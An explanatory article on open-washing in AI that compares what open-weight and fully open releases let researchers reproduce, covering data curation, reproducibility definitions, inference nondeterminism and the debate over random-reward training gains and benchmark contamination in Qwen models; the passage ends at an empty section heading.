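# Open-washing in AI: what can be reproduced when training data and compute methods are withheld

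## The parts of an AI release and four meanings of reproducibility

Open-washing means taking credit for openness while withholding what people expect an open release to include. In artificial intelligence, the charge mostly concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine its outputs, and calls the model open or open source. The developer keeps private the training text, how it was selected, and much of the engineering. Critics object that outsiders can use such a model but cannot check how it came to behave as it does.

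According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most models that people call open source are more accurately called "open-weight", because their developers do not release the training code or datasets. How much this hinders science depends on which parts are missing and what a researcher is trying to repeat.

### From raw data to a released model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good example to follow because its makers published the intermediate steps. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

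They began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, containing 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, very short and very long pages, pages full of repetition and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted long passages that recurred across the collection, which cut the remaining text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the starting number.

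Classifiers then sorted these pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team added scientific papers, computer code, mathematics pages and encyclopedias to make a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, then drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from it. The team repeated code, raising it from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, and reduced web pages from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. To find good proportions, the team trained many small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicted test performance from the mixture. This selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing is called data curation. A developer who says only that a model learned from web pages and code tells outsiders almost nothing about how the data was curated.

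In pretraining, software runs the data mix through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Each step covered about 8 million tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006 and then fell along a cosine curve, which the team cut short at 5.5 trillion tokens. Two brief stages followed, one rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the other in long documents. Such settings and the order of the data make up the training recipe. The software also saved checkpoints (copies of the weights made during training) and logs. Custom routines and other engineering let each GPU (the type of chip that does the training) process 1,960 tokens per second, about 41% of its theoretical capacity. Such methods, which make a run faster or cheaper on given hardware, are called compute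 optimisations.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For the Olmo 3 "Think" model, post-training had three steps: training on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly. The first large Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, from the start of training to evaluation. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, excluding the research needed to develop the training recipe.

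Each stage leaves behind things that a developer can publish or keep:

| Stage | Part | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Curation | Source pool and final training mix | Search for a fact or a test question; train on the data |
| Curation | Code for filtering, deduplication and mixing | Check the selection, or repeat it on new data |
| Pretraining | Training code and settings | Run the training procedure, or change it |
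| Pretraining | Logs and intermediate checkpoints | See when an ability appears; find where a new run departs from the old one |
| Post-training | Example answers, preference pairs, reward rules | Repeat or alter the steps that made the model an assistant |
| Release | Final weights, tokenizer, inference code | Run the model, examine it, train it further |
| Release | Evaluation code and prompts | Check the reported scores |

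Some papers divide a release into more parts. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) separates the code for processing, cleaning and loading data from the code for generating artificial data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) adds the weights of reward models, which grade answers during post-training.

An item marked as released may also differ from what the developer used. One transparency criterion in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) credits developers for releasing training code even if they trained their own models with different code. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues released are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs.

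### Why weights are not like source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary file that a machine can run but people can hardly read. Publishing only the binary does not make a program open source. In *Open source AI isn't open source*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that a model's weights are the output of a very expensive compilation, so releasing only the weights is releasing a binary. Another commenter replies that the comparison fails for modification, because most of the changes people want to make to a language model require only the weights.

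The reply is strong. Hardly anyone chooses to edit a binary, whereas fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of new examples) starts from the weights. Even developers who hold all the data work this way. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of a Swiss public model family added images and sound in the second generation by training the first generation's weights further, rather than starting again from raw text.

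But fine-tuning cannot make every change. A proposal in Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of the Linux operating system, argued that the training data and training program are the source code, and that treating fine-tuning as the only modification worth protecting excludes users who could modify a model more deeply. Lawfare, a law and policy publication, similarly argues that users of Meta's Llama 3.2 can adjust its weights, but without the training data they cannot retrain the model to generate new ones. A user who wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen certain documents would need to retrain it.

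The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks for the "preferred form" for making modifications and holds that weights alone do not meet this standard. Source code is the preferred form for nearly every change to an ordinary program, but the preferred form for a trained model depends on the change. This is why comparing weights to a compiled program persuades some people and irritates others.

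### Closed, open-weight, open-source and fully open

Users can access a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a slightly stricter standard, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the probability the model assigns to every possible next token.

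A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, data-processing and training code, and usually intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is one example. Apertus is another, and Xu and colleagues divide openness into five parts: weights, data, code, recipes and values, where values means a published charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on AMD chips, with checkpoints from every major training stage. Pythia, a set of 16 models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, is an older example. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that every Pythia model was trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can study the effects of an intervention in training.

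The label "open-source AI" is contested partly because "open source" already had two meanings. In science, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public, while in software it also refers to standard licences that let people modify and redistribute a program. A release can fit one meaning but not the other. The *International AI Safety Report* cites BigScience's BLOOM as a model whose weights, data and code are public but whose licence restricts what people may do with it. The definition in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it, so a model can qualify as open source without being fully open.

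### Four meanings of reproducibility

Suppose a researcher wants to reproduce Olmo 3.1 Think's reported score of 78.1% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. "Reproduce" could mean at least four things here.

*Re-evaluation* is running the released weights on the same problems under the same conditions and checking the reported outputs or scores. *Exact rerun* is repeating the original training and obtaining identical weights. *Equivalent retraining* is training a new model from the disclosed materials and obtaining comparable behaviour, here a score close to 78.1%. *Independent replication* is testing a published finding with different data, code or models. It suits general claims better than single scores. For example, Ettinger and colleagues found that their tuned data mixture gave better results than the pool's natural proportions, and another laboratory could test whether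 the same holds for its own corpus and model.

| Released part | Re-evaluation | Exact rerun | Equivalent retraining | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights, tokenizer, inference code | Needed | Needed, for comparison | Helpful | Not needed |
| Evaluation code and prompts | Needed | Not needed | Needed | A description is enough |
| Training data | Not needed | Needed, in the original order | Needed, or a description good enough to assemble similar data | Not needed |
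| Curation code | Not needed | Not needed if the exact tokens are public | Needed if the final mix is not public | A description is enough |
| Training code and recipe | Not needed | Needed, with random seeds | Needed | A description is enough |
| Hardware and software versions | Helpful | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Logs and checkpoints | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |

Weights therefore provide most of what is needed to re-evaluate a model but very little of what is needed to retrain it. Independent replication requires none of the original files, only a sufficiently exact description of what the first team did. If the replication fails, though, researchers would need the original materials to tell whether the cause was the data, the settings or chance.

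An exact rerun, which recreates the same weights, is hard to achieve even when nothing is withheld. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) train small search models from public data at the University of Waterloo. They expect repeated runs to produce different weights even with the same code, data and random seed, because hardware, software environments and some operations vary. They instead ask that a rerun support the reported claims within a reasonable range, which is equivalent retraining, and they admit that deciding what is reasonable takes judgment. It would be unfair to fault developers who withhold data for making an exact rerun impossible, since it might be impossible even with the data.

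### Openness and reproducibility are separate questions

Lin and colleagues represent training as a network. Its points are artifacts, such as a text corpus, a set of examples or a set of weights. Its arrows are computations, each with its code and settings, that turn artifacts into new ones. (Formally, it is a directed hypergraph, because one arrow can start from several points, as fine-tuning starts from both weights and examples.) They call a model fully open and "sovereign" if every point and arrow upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. Rerunning a computation is an attempt at reproduction.

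On this view, a release is open if its materials are publicly available, and reproducible if they work as described. Lin and colleagues imagine an organisation that shares its data and code with a partner under a non-disclosure agreement. The partner may be able to reproduce everything, even though none of it is open. Conversely, a public repository may produce a worse model than described. People who rely on public materials also don't always check them. The Waterloo group started some of its own experiments from a checkpoint by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, and trusted his published recipe without running it. Because the recipe is public, anyone with enough computing power could run it and report a failure.

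The tracing also has to stop somewhere. Lin and colleagues accept well-known corpora as starting points, although each was produced by earlier crawling and filtering. They leave undecided whether a model counts as fully open if a proprietary system wrote some of its training data. Olmo 3 has a milder dependence of this kind. Its makers screened scientific papers for personal information with Google's Gemma 3, which they class as open-weight. Anyone can train on the filtered papers, but repeating the filtering requires a model that is not fully open.

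### The word open-washing and the critics' argument

The word "open-washing" dates from June 2009, when Michelle Thorne derived it from "greenwashing" after a Berlin discussion of openness. She applied it to marketing that presents a product as open although it is not, and gave Coca-Cola's "Open Happiness" campaign as one example. She thought openness was easy to abuse because it had no strict definition or ideology. She also noted that the Free Software Foundation maintained the definition of free software while nobody did the same for openness, but she did not settle whether a caretaker would help.

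Riehle (2024), in *What is "openwashing" (in software)?*, is sceptical of the term, arguing that supporters of community projects use it in disputes over business models to shame commercial open-source companies. Its meaning in research is closer to the one at issue in AI. FORRT's glossary entry *Open washing* defines it as claiming openness to gain the appearance of rigour or the prestige associated with open practices. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, accuse generative AI companies of open-washing. They describe a "release by blogpost" strategy, in which a company announces an open model with tables of test scores that resemble a scientific paper, but without technical documentation or peer review. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) points out that cases of open-washing are hard to identify without agreement on what openness means in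 AI.

Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report scholars' warning that selective disclosure can bring reputational benefits without meaningful reproducibility.

1. *Calling a model open brings its developer benefits.* Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite admiring press coverage of Llama and the exemptions for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act.
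2. *People grant these benefits because they associate openness with transparency, reproducibility and freedom to modify.* This does not hold for every audience. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum about open models, know very well that data and code are missing and value the models anyway. Enthusiasts are probably better informed than journalists or legislators.
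3. *Reproducing a model in a scientifically useful sense requires its training data, curation and recipe, and in practice the compute optimisations as well.* The claim is plausible for retraining and false for re-evaluation. Stoltz and colleagues add that frozen weights help social scientists repeat studies that use a model as an instrument.
4. *Many models described as open come with weights and without those other parts.* This is a matter for counting, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found it true of many of the more than 45 systems they surveyed.
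5. *Developers could disclose more and choose not to.* The omission is easier to establish than the motive, since Liesenfeld and Dingemanse themselves grant that disclosure can carry commercial risk and legal exposure.
6. *Therefore these developers take credit for a scientific benefit that their releases do not provide.*

A charge of open-washing depends on what a developer claims as much as on what it withholds. If a company publishes a model's weights, says plainly that the data is private and never uses the words "open source", it is hard to accuse of open-washing, even though researchers are no better able to retrain the model.

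## What researchers can establish from weights alone

Many studies of language models don't require retraining one. For example, a psychologist may test whether a model's answers show a human bias, or a linguist may test whether it has learned a rule of grammar. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues ask how much access such studies need. They identify three problems with using closed models in research and argue that downloadable weights solve most of them.

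Researchers look for findings that should hold beyond a single occasion. Other people can check a mathematical proof from a closed model without using the model, but to check a researcher's claim that the model is good at mathematics, they need to be able to test the model itself.

### The versioning problem

Companies update closed models, sometimes without announcing it, so two researchers who use the same product a few months apart may be testing different models. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that experiment, because the March and June versions are no longer available.

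OpenAI offers dated versions of some models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Naming one in a paper helps only while that version remains available, which may not be long. OpenAI's developer reference page listed shutdown dates of 23 July 2026 for gpt-5.1-chat-latest and 10 August for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. A company could solve the problem by keeping old versions running and guaranteeing that they had not changed, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did this.

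Downloaded weights don't change, so anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model years later and, if the licence allows, share it. The developer may replace or remove the files on its website, so researchers should keep a copy and record where and when they downloaded it.

It is less clear how much using open-weight models would improve published research. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. The other 13 could not be run because materials were missing, a problem open weights would not have fixed. The paper nevertheless recommends that researchers include an open model as a baseline.

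### The credit assignment problem

A product such as ChatGPT contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, filter the answer or use several models. If it gets a sum right, a calculator may have done the arithmetic. The company also chooses the decoding method, which picks each token from the probabilities the model computes, and rarely discloses it. So if one product beats another on a test, a researcher cannot tell whether it contains the better model.

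Researchers with the weights can run the model by itself, choose the instructions and decoding method, and add other components one at a time. Not every study needs this, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers studying how chatbots affect users should generally study the chatbots people actually use.

The benefit also depends on who runs the weights. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used eight open-weight models to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and followed the usual advice to set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most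 of the variation arose within hosting companies, so using only one company would not have removed it. The labels never varied on the team's own hardware. Using an open-weight model through someone else's service can therefore reintroduce much of the uncertainty of a closed one.

### The information restriction problem

A closed service usually returns only the chosen text, without the probabilities of the alternatives. A hospital testing a model for diagnosis, for example, would want to know how much probability the model gave to the second and third most likely diseases. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it computes.

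Some companies have provided a few of these probabilities, but they can stop. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message for some GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities.)

Weights give researchers access to every probability and to the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified 258 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that needed a model's weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internal workings and 27% compressed it to run on less hardware. Some researchers traced how particular layers contribute to a prediction, while others edited layers to see whether the model would then answer unethical requests. In a comparison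 set of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost always just sent prompts and read the replies. Because the 258 papers were selected for needing weights, the percentages do not show how common such work is in AI research generally, but they do show that researchers do this work and that closed services mostly do not allow it.

### A worked example: "has" or "have"

To test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, a linguist can compare the probabilities it gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Hu and Levy (2023) use this pair in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

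If each word is one token, the probability of the correct sentence is a product of four terms:

P(Every) × P(child, given "Every") × P(has, given "Every child") × P(studied, given "Every child has")

The incorrect sentence has the same first two terms, so they cancel when the linguist divides one sentence's probability by the other's. The ratio then measures how much more probable "has" is than "have" after "Every child", adjusted for how probable "studied" is after each.

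Now suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" a probability of 0.05% after "Every child". Even a service that sampled directly from these probabilities would produce "have" only about once in 2,000 attempts, and the linguist would need many thousands of attempts to estimate the ratio. With the weights, the linguist can read both numbers from a single calculation.

Instead of measuring the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, researchers can ask it which is better English. This also tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar. A model might follow a grammatical rule perfectly and still fail because its training data never included the word "grammatical". Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, using 735 sentence pairs for grammar. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best results, so a wrong answer to a question about grammar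 is weak evidence that the model lacks the rule. Michaelov and colleagues add that the question format may favour large and heavily fine-tuned models, which would make closed products look better than they are in comparisons.

Three of Hu and Levy's six models were closed. The experiment needs only probabilities, which OpenAI let users obtain at the time. But two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users request them for arbitrary tokens from one of its models. Researchers who have a model's weights can compute the probabilities themselves, so they don't depend on a company to keep providing them.

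Researchers who have a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to a sentence, but that probability can be hard to interpret. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that the probability of a sentence depends on its message as well as its grammar. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the incorrect "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than several.

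In their model, a writer has a message *m*, which occurs with probability P(*m*), and makes a grammatical error with a small probability *ε*, choosing among *K* possible errors. The correct sentence then has a probability of about P(*m*) × (1 − *ε*), and a version with one particular error has a probability of about P(*m*) × (1 − *ε*) × *ε*/*K*. Dividing the first by the second gives *K*/*ε*, which doesn't depend on the message. This is why linguists compare pairs of sentences that have the same meaning and differ only in a single error.

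Hu and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a model that knows grammar to give all correct sentences a higher probability than all incorrect ones, since a correct sentence with an unusual message can easily be less probable than an incorrect one with a common message. They tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the results supported them. Critics of testing models on sentence pairs think a model that knew grammar should rank all correct sentences higher, and they also object that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner.

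### The verdicts

Michaelov and colleagues reach the following conclusions about what each kind of access allows:

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that others can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Enough only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Enough only if, in addition, the researcher can separate the model from the rest of the product | Enough |
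| Explain a model from its behaviour | Enough only if, in addition, the service supplies the necessary probabilities | Enough |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The checklist at the end of the same paper is stricter than the table about what open weights can establish. According to the checklist, a general claim about a model's abilities, or a claim that some feature of its design caused its behaviour, may also require information about its training data. The reason is contamination. If the test questions were in the training data, as seems to have happened with some Qwen models, a high score may reflect memory. Weights are therefore enough to establish that a model scored 80% on a test, but may not be enough to establish that it can do mathematics.

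### Why the same weights can give different scores

Even a benchmark score depends on more than the weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models with five inference engines, the programs that load weights and generate text, and compared the results with those of a standard reference program. They kept the prompts, hardware and decoding settings the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

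Most of this gap had mundane causes. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words by default, which is unhelpful when a model has to repeat numbers in a calculation. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two effects overlap, so these gains cannot be summed. For three of the other four models, GSM8K scores differed by less than half a point across all the programs.

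Rounding causes the rest. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests it processes together). The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. A different word may then change all the text after it.

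Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero on AIME and about 0.1 points on the larger set.

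Researchers can reduce the problem of a model giving different outputs across runs by using more precise numbers, or by running a test many times and reporting the average with error bars. They can also make the calculations independent of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab did this with the model Qwen3-8B and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. That method works only within one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get identical results across different types.

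Papers often omit the information needed to repeat a test. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Only 3,860 of these linked to a GitHub repository that listed the required software. Among the 2,257 papers that shared no code, 36% named the inference engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, replacing only the routine for attention, a central calculation in these models, changed the output text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

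These findings make small differences between models hard to trust, but re-evaluation is still useful. Pape and colleagues' five models kept the same ranking as with the reference program in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test, though this is unsurprising because most of the models' scores were far apart. Open weights also let researchers find out why two scores disagree. Pape and colleagues could remove the extra token and run the test again, whereas a user of a closed service would not have known the token was there.

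### Questions about why a model behaves as it does

Suppose the linguist finds that the model strongly favours "Every child has studied". They can use the weights to look for the parts of the model responsible, switch those parts off and see whether the effect disappears. This can show how the finished model produces the effect, but not how training led to it.

The linguist would want to search the training data to find out whether the model had learned a general rule or had just seen "every child has" many times. Checkpoints saved during training would show when the preference appeared. Gradients, which measure how a training example pushes the weights up or down, could help identify the most influential examples, but only if the linguist had the examples. Several training runs with different random seeds would show whether the result was a fluke of one run. Fully open model families such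 as Pythia provide much of this material. According to Miller and colleagues, none of the models in their study of open-weight research had public pretraining data.

Fine-tuning can provide some of the missing evidence. The linguist could train the model on sentences with the wrong verb and measure how quickly the preference weakened. That would show how the model responds to new data, but the linguist would still be guessing at what originally caused the preference.

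Outsiders who have a model's weights can repeat tests on it and sometimes overturn published results, so the critics' complaint that open-weight releases offer little scientific reproducibility is too broad. Stoltz and colleagues describe a team that tried to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The team did not find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than other sources had. Anyone with an original model's weights can measure its score and help settle such a dispute.

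Outsiders who have only the weights cannot test a developer's claim that a particular dataset or method made the model good at something.

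## How withheld training data leaves findings unexplained

In June 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, became much better at mathematics when they trained it with random rewards. The model's weights can be downloaded, so other teams could repeat the training, and some saw the same improvement. More than a year later, researchers still disagree about the cause. Several explanations depend on what was in the model's earlier training data, which Alibaba has not released.

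### Rewarding a model at random

The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks whose answers a program can check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) credits the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that several groups have since tried to rebuild. During training, the model writes several responses to each problem. A checker extracts the final answer from each response, compares it with the answer key, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

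In GRPO, a common version of the method, the training software then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their adjusted scores are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the software changes the weights to make the first and third responses more probable and the other two less probable. When the rewards come from an answer key, this favours correct responses.

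Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the answer key with increasingly poor substitutes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test made up of 500 competition problems. Its score then rose under every rule they tried:

| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the one the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
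| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| it wins a coin flip | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin-flip result is the strangest, because on average the rewards favour no response over another. Even if most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO pushes those down by as much as it pushes the rewarded ones up.

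Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse under the same random and incorrect rewards. Qwen gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

This result affects other research because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models. If random rewards add 21 points, a 20-point gain is weak evidence that a new method works. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gap between model families in another study. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

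Part of Qwen's gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu included this paper in their check of seven reinforcement-learning papers, which Stoltz and colleagues describe. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment by the chip company Graphcore, gives the rival starting score as 64.3%. Random rewards took the model to 70.8%, so their gain would be only 6.5 points from that start, and the gain from correct rewards would shrink to 14.2. This assumes that the two starting scores come from comparable tests, which is doubtful because prompts and settings vary. Chandak and colleagues accept that some of their comparisons with official Qwen scores are not entirely fair. Even a smaller gain from random rewards would still need explaining, as would the difference between Qwen and Llama.

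### Code habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. It had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and well under half of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

To test whether the code was responsible for the gains, they made the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and OLMo2-7B's from 9.0% to 7.8%. So random training may have strengthened a useful habit that Qwen already had and the other models lacked.

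Shao and colleagues conjecture that Qwen's pretraining data contained many worked solutions with code, but they could not check this. They included OLMo models partly in the hope that later researchers would use OLMo's open training data to find out where such behavior comes from.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Clipping is a feature of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. Once the probability has risen past the upper limit, the software stops applying rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the average push is upward.

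Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, use an example to show why this favours tokens that are already probable. If a token has a probability of 50%, its limits are 40% and 60%, and random updates can move it past either. If a token has a probability of 85%, its upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach. It can receive only the upward push, so over many updates it becomes more probable still.

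Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. They trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that with these settings the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. By contrast, Shao and colleagues had found no dependable gain without clipping over 650 steps, although individual runs improved by chance. They still give clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

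Researchers can settle this part of the dispute without Alibaba's training data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can switch clipping on and off, and more runs should show who is right. But clipping could only explain why the model does more of what it already tended to do. Researchers still would not know whether Qwen was working problems out or remembering the answers.

### Testing for memorised problems

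If Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems together with their answers, random training might simply have made the model more likely to recall them. Wu and colleagues could not inspect the data, so they tested for memorization. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

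| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Wu and colleagues gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question about divisors. Given only 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%.

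Some endings are easy to guess, and both models exactly completed 5% of LiveMathBench problems when shown 80% of each one. But guessing cannot plausibly explain Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500, especially since the same model scored zero on newer tests. The evidence that Qwen had read much of MATH-500 is strong, although it is harder to establish whether this caused the gains from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on problems it could not have memorised. Their program, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. They used one set of five-step expressions and one set of ten-step expressions. They trained on 700 from each set and tested on the remaining 300.

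The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would hardly ever earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers *a* and the correct answer is *b*, the reward is

1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

(They also add a tiny constant to |*b*| so the formula works when *b* is zero.) For example, if the correct answer is 8,586 and the model outputs 8,586.5, the score drops by 0.25 for the absolute error and by almost nothing for the relative error, leaving about 0.75.

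With these rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and the gains gradually disappeared on the ten-step ones. When Wu and colleagues inverted the rewards, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards had seemed to work.

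The comparison suggests memorisation, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of problems. MATH-500 has competition problems written in words, while RandomCalculation has long sums. The gains could have disappeared because a habit that helps with the first kind doesn't help with the second.

Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen's responses before and after training with random rewards, using a measure of shared text that runs from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on five-step sums. They take the higher overlap as a sign that the model was recalling memorized answers to MATH-500. But training with correct rewards produced nearly the same difference, 0.56 against 0.23, so much of the gap may come from the type of problem.

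Open weights also let researchers look for memorisation inside the model. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that random and other spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 switch from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, intervened on individual neurons and concluded that the middle layers retrieve the answers and later layers adapt to what was retrieved. They also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which memorised answers are unlikely to explain, and tentatively attributed these to better formatting or to abilities the model had not been using.

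### Arguing about a corpus outsiders cannot search

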